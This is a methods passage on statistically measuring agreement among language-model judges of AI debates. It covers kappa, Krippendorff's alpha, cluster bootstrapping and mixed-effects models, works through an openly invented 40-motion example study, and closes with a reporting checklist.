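A model judge's kappa with people means little without the kappa between people (see the earlier section on cutoffs). The direction of disagreements also matters, and kappa doesn't show it. If a model gives Opposition 20 debates that a person gave to Proposition, and gives Proposition 5 that the person gave to Opposition, swapping the 20 and the 5 would leave kappa unchanged. Data in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) show such a pattern. Language models debated opinion questions and labelled how far each of their replies agreed with the previous speaker. A separate model then rated the same replies without seeing the labels. Exact agreement was 82–92% and kappa 0.71–0.85, but the rater marked 19–28% of the replies labelled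 "leaning agree" as "strongly agree". A study that counted only strong agreement would get different results from the two sets of labels.

On a moral motion, six people might choose Opposition and four Proposition. If the majority verdict is the answer key, a model that chooses Proposition is marked wrong even though four of the ten people agree with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* describes this problem for any item where raters must pick one of several reasonable ratings. Calculating kappa between the model and each person separately at least keeps the minority's verdicts in the comparison.

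Having the same judge evaluate a debate again with the sides swapped measures that judge's consistency. The result needs a baseline because some judges change their verdicts even when they see the same debate again unchanged.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) shows why a test of order effects needs a baseline. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments in legal disputes changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. The paper compared this with how consistently the models decided the cases without arguments. Rerunning the cases with the same arguments in the same order would have been a closer comparison, since arguments may make a judge less stable whatever their order.

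Verdicts that change when the order of the answers is swapped also deserve less trust. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judge models compared pairs of answers. Their first verdicts matched the answer key on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the order did not change the verdict, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it did.

### A study of 40 motions

Suppose a city council wants to know whether an AI judge's recommendation would stay the same if a different judge were used. Researchers choose 40 policy motions. Models X and Y debate each motion twice, with X arguing for Opposition in the first debate and Y in the second. Five language models judge all 80 debates. They may call a tie, in which case the council would send the motion back for redrafting.

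The researchers make their choices before seeing any verdicts. They want to know whether two judges would give the same verdict on the same debate. The council cares about policies, not debaters, so the researchers code verdicts by side. They code a tie as a third category because it has its own consequence. They expect a few unreadable answers and will leave them missing. Because the panel's data will have gaps and the three verdicts have no order, they choose nominal Krippendorff's alpha.

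The invented results below list votes for Opposition, votes for Proposition and ties, in that order.

| Number of motions | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5–0–0 | 5–0–0 |
| 5 | 0–5–0 | 0–5–0 |
| 6 | 5–0–0 | 4–1–0 |
| 6 | 1–4–0 | 0–4–0 |
| 6 | 4–0–1 | 3–2–0 |
| 4 | 2–2–1 | 1–3–1 |
| 4 | 3–1–0 | 2–3–0 |

Ten of the 400 verdicts are missing. The other 390 are 224 for Opposition, 152 for Proposition and 14 ties. Judges agree in 556 of 760 pairs, or 73%. Observed disagreement, weighted as alpha requires, is 0.267 and expected disagreement is 0.518, so alpha is 1 − 0.267/0.518, or 0.49.

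The researchers then check how much their choices affect alpha. It would be 0.54 if they treated ties as a midpoint and 0.56 if they treated them as missing values. The ten gaps have a limited effect, because alpha stays between 0.42 and 0.50 whatever values fill them.

Coding the verdicts by debater would also give an alpha of 0.49, but most of the agreement is about sides, not about which model debates better. On 32 of the 40 motions, the same side won a majority in both debates, so X and Y won once each. X won both debates on only four motions, and Y on none. On the remaining four, the first debate had no majority winner. The verdicts can't show whether the agreement about sides comes from the motions or from a lean that the judges share.

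### Why the interval should come from whole motions

To bootstrap a 95% interval for this study, the researchers would draw 40 motions at random from the 40, allowing repeats. For each draw, they would include both of the motion's debates, with all their verdicts and any gaps in them, and they would count a motion drawn twice as two separate motions. They would then calculate alpha and repeat this several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting alphas.

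The unit they draw makes a large difference. These intervals are approximations for the invented study.

| What the researchers draw | Approximate 95% interval for alpha |
|---|---|
| Single verdicts | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Whole debates | 0.37 to 0.60 |
| Whole motions | 0.34 to 0.63 |

Resampling single verdicts gives an interval about half as wide as it should be. The five verdicts on a debate respond to the same speeches, so a one-sided debate produces five matching verdicts, but this method treats them as independent evidence. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) likewise argues that resampling repeated tests of one item separately makes the intervals too narrow.

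A second problem for agreement between judges is that the same verdict can be drawn twice in a resample and is then counted as agreeing with itself. With five judges, about one in five pairs within a debate is a verdict and its copy. This moves the centre of the interval from 0.49 to about 0.59, so the interval doesn't contain the alpha calculated from the real data.

Drawing whole debates solves both problems but ignores the link between two debates on one motion. If the motion is easy, the judges will probably agree in both. A standard formula, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to clustered test questions, gives the increase in variance as

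1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of units per cluster and r is the correlation between them. In the 40-motion study, m is 2 and the two debates' contributions to alpha have a correlation of about 0.62. The variance is therefore 1.62 times as large as for 80 unrelated debates, and the interval is about 27% wider.

Even a weak correlation within clusters can greatly increase variance when the clusters are large. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) examined whether judges' verdicts flipped on 100,668 altered prompts, about 104 for each of 972 items. A correlation of 0.10 between flips on prompts from the same item would multiply the variance of the average flip rate by about 11.

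In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) studied real AI debates, in which four models debated 71 motions in six languages, and measured how closely each turn's arguments resembled earlier ones. Because the 426 debates came from only 71 motions, Lai resampled whole motions 5,000 times, keeping each motion's language versions together.

A dataset can have far fewer clusters than its size suggests. The news-summary benchmark in *Agreement Without Alignment* had 400 summaries but only 25 source articles, and the researchers drew whole articles. With very few clusters, even the correct method becomes unreliable. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) obtained narrow intervals from five datasets and warns that they reflect how similar those datasets were, not a large amount of evidence. A debate study with five motions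 would have the same problem however many judges it had.

Resampling the motions shows how alpha might vary with other motions of the same kind, but it keeps the five judges fixed. Drawing judges with replacement would bring back the problem of copies, because a judge drawn twice always agrees with itself. Researchers can instead leave out one judge at a time and report the range of alphas, which will reveal an eccentric judge. However, five judges are too few to show much about judges in general.

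### When a statistical model tells more

An alpha of 0.49 doesn't show why judges disagreed. A model with separate terms can help with that. For verdicts that name a winner, it could be

log-odds that Opposition wins = side + motion + judge ± debater

where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that Opposition wins divided by the chance that Proposition wins. The side term is Opposition's average advantage. The motion term is how much stronger or weaker Opposition is on a particular motion, and the judge term is how far a judge leans towards Opposition compared with the others. The researcher adds the debater term when X argues for Opposition and subtracts it when Y does. A further term for each debate would allow for speeches that went unusually well or badly.

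In the 40-motion study, Opposition received 60% of the 376 verdicts that named a winner, and X received 57%. Alpha does not measure either advantage. The model estimates both at once, with an interval for each, and shows whether judges differ mainly in their leanings or in their reactions to particular debates. It is most useful when the design is uneven, for example because some judges skipped the debates in which X argued for Opposition. Simple percentages would then mix differences between judges with differences between debaters.

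When the design is balanced, a regression may add little to a comparison of averages. Lai found that Chinese debates repeated earlier arguments more than English ones, by 0.047 on a similarity scale. A regression with a separate term for each motion, plus terms for side, role, turn and model, gave a difference of 0.046.

Separate terms for every motion work less well with win-or-lose verdicts. In 14 of the 40 motions, all ten verdicts went to the same side. The best-fitting term for each of those motions is infinite, so they contribute nothing to the estimates for judges or debaters. Treating the motion terms as draws from a common distribution, known as random effects, avoids this. With only five judges, an ordinary term for each judge is usually better, because five values give a poor estimate of how much judges vary in general.

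For scores, the same approach divides the variance among its sources. Psychologists call it generalizability theory, and the ICC is its simplest case. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models score the same texts on several qualities, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between texts. The rest came from some models scoring higher overall than others and from models reacting differently to the same text. Adjusting each model's average could fix only the first.

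These models also show which errors more data will reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over more items, prompt wordings and repeats reduces the random error from each, but the effect of the chosen model or scoring method remains until the researcher varies that choice. Judging 400 motions instead of 40 would estimate the side term more precisely, but any lean shared by all five judges would remain in the estimate.

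If the council only wants to know how often a second judge would overturn a verdict, raw agreement and alpha are enough. A statistical model adds assumptions about the shape of the effects, and handling ties requires either a model for ordered outcomes or a separate analysis.

### A checklist for reporting

Rao and Callison-Burch found that papers rarely explain how they handled ties, invalid answers and abstentions. Their eleven-point checklist asks researchers to name the scale first, then report the counts and choices behind each coefficient. This version adapts the checklist to debates and fills it in for the 40-motion study.

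| Item | Entry for the 40-motion study |
|---|---|
| Question and coding | Would another judge give the same verdict on this debate? Coded by side |
| Design | 40 motions, two debates each with sides swapped, five judges for all 80 debates |
| Raw agreement | 73% of judge pairs (556 of 760) |
| Marginals by side | 224 Opposition, 152 Proposition, 14 ties |
| Marginals by judge | Each judge chose Opposition in 41 to 48 of 78 verdicts |
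| Coefficient and weights | Krippendorff's alpha with nominal distances, 0.49 |
| Ties | Third category; 0.54 as a midpoint, 0.56 as missing |
| Missing verdicts | 10 of 400, two per judge, left missing; alpha 0.42 to 0.50 however filled |
| Interval | 0.34 to 0.63, from drawing whole motions |

A study should also report each judge's marginals, because a pooled figure can hide a difference between judges or suggest one that isn't there. In Yagubyan's comparison of answers, one judge's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, and the other's did on 17. A test against an even split was significant only for the first judge, but a difference of four questions is weak evidence that one judge favours the first answer more than the other does.

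Ties and missing verdicts need their own entries, which should give their counts and the rule for handling them. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against comparing two kappas of 0.7 when judges abstained on 40% of one sample and 5% of the other.

Researchers who use several topics or scoring criteria should state whether they pooled all the verdicts to calculate one coefficient or averaged separate coefficients. Pooling gives more weight to topics with more debates, and differences between topics can raise the pooled alpha. If Opposition wins nearly every debate about taxes and Proposition wins nearly every debate about parks, judges could have a high pooled alpha but values near zero within each topic. If all the verdicts on a topic are the same, its alpha should be reported as "undefined", with the verdict counts, instead of as 0 or 1.

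Rao and Callison-Burch also ask for precision and recall, which measure a judge's errors against human labels. These don't apply to a moral debate without an answer key, and treating one judge's verdicts as the key would count the other judges' disagreements as errors. A file with one row per verdict, listing the motion, debate, judge, side, debater and speaking order, is more useful because other researchers can use it to recode the verdicts, choose another coefficient or resample whole motions.
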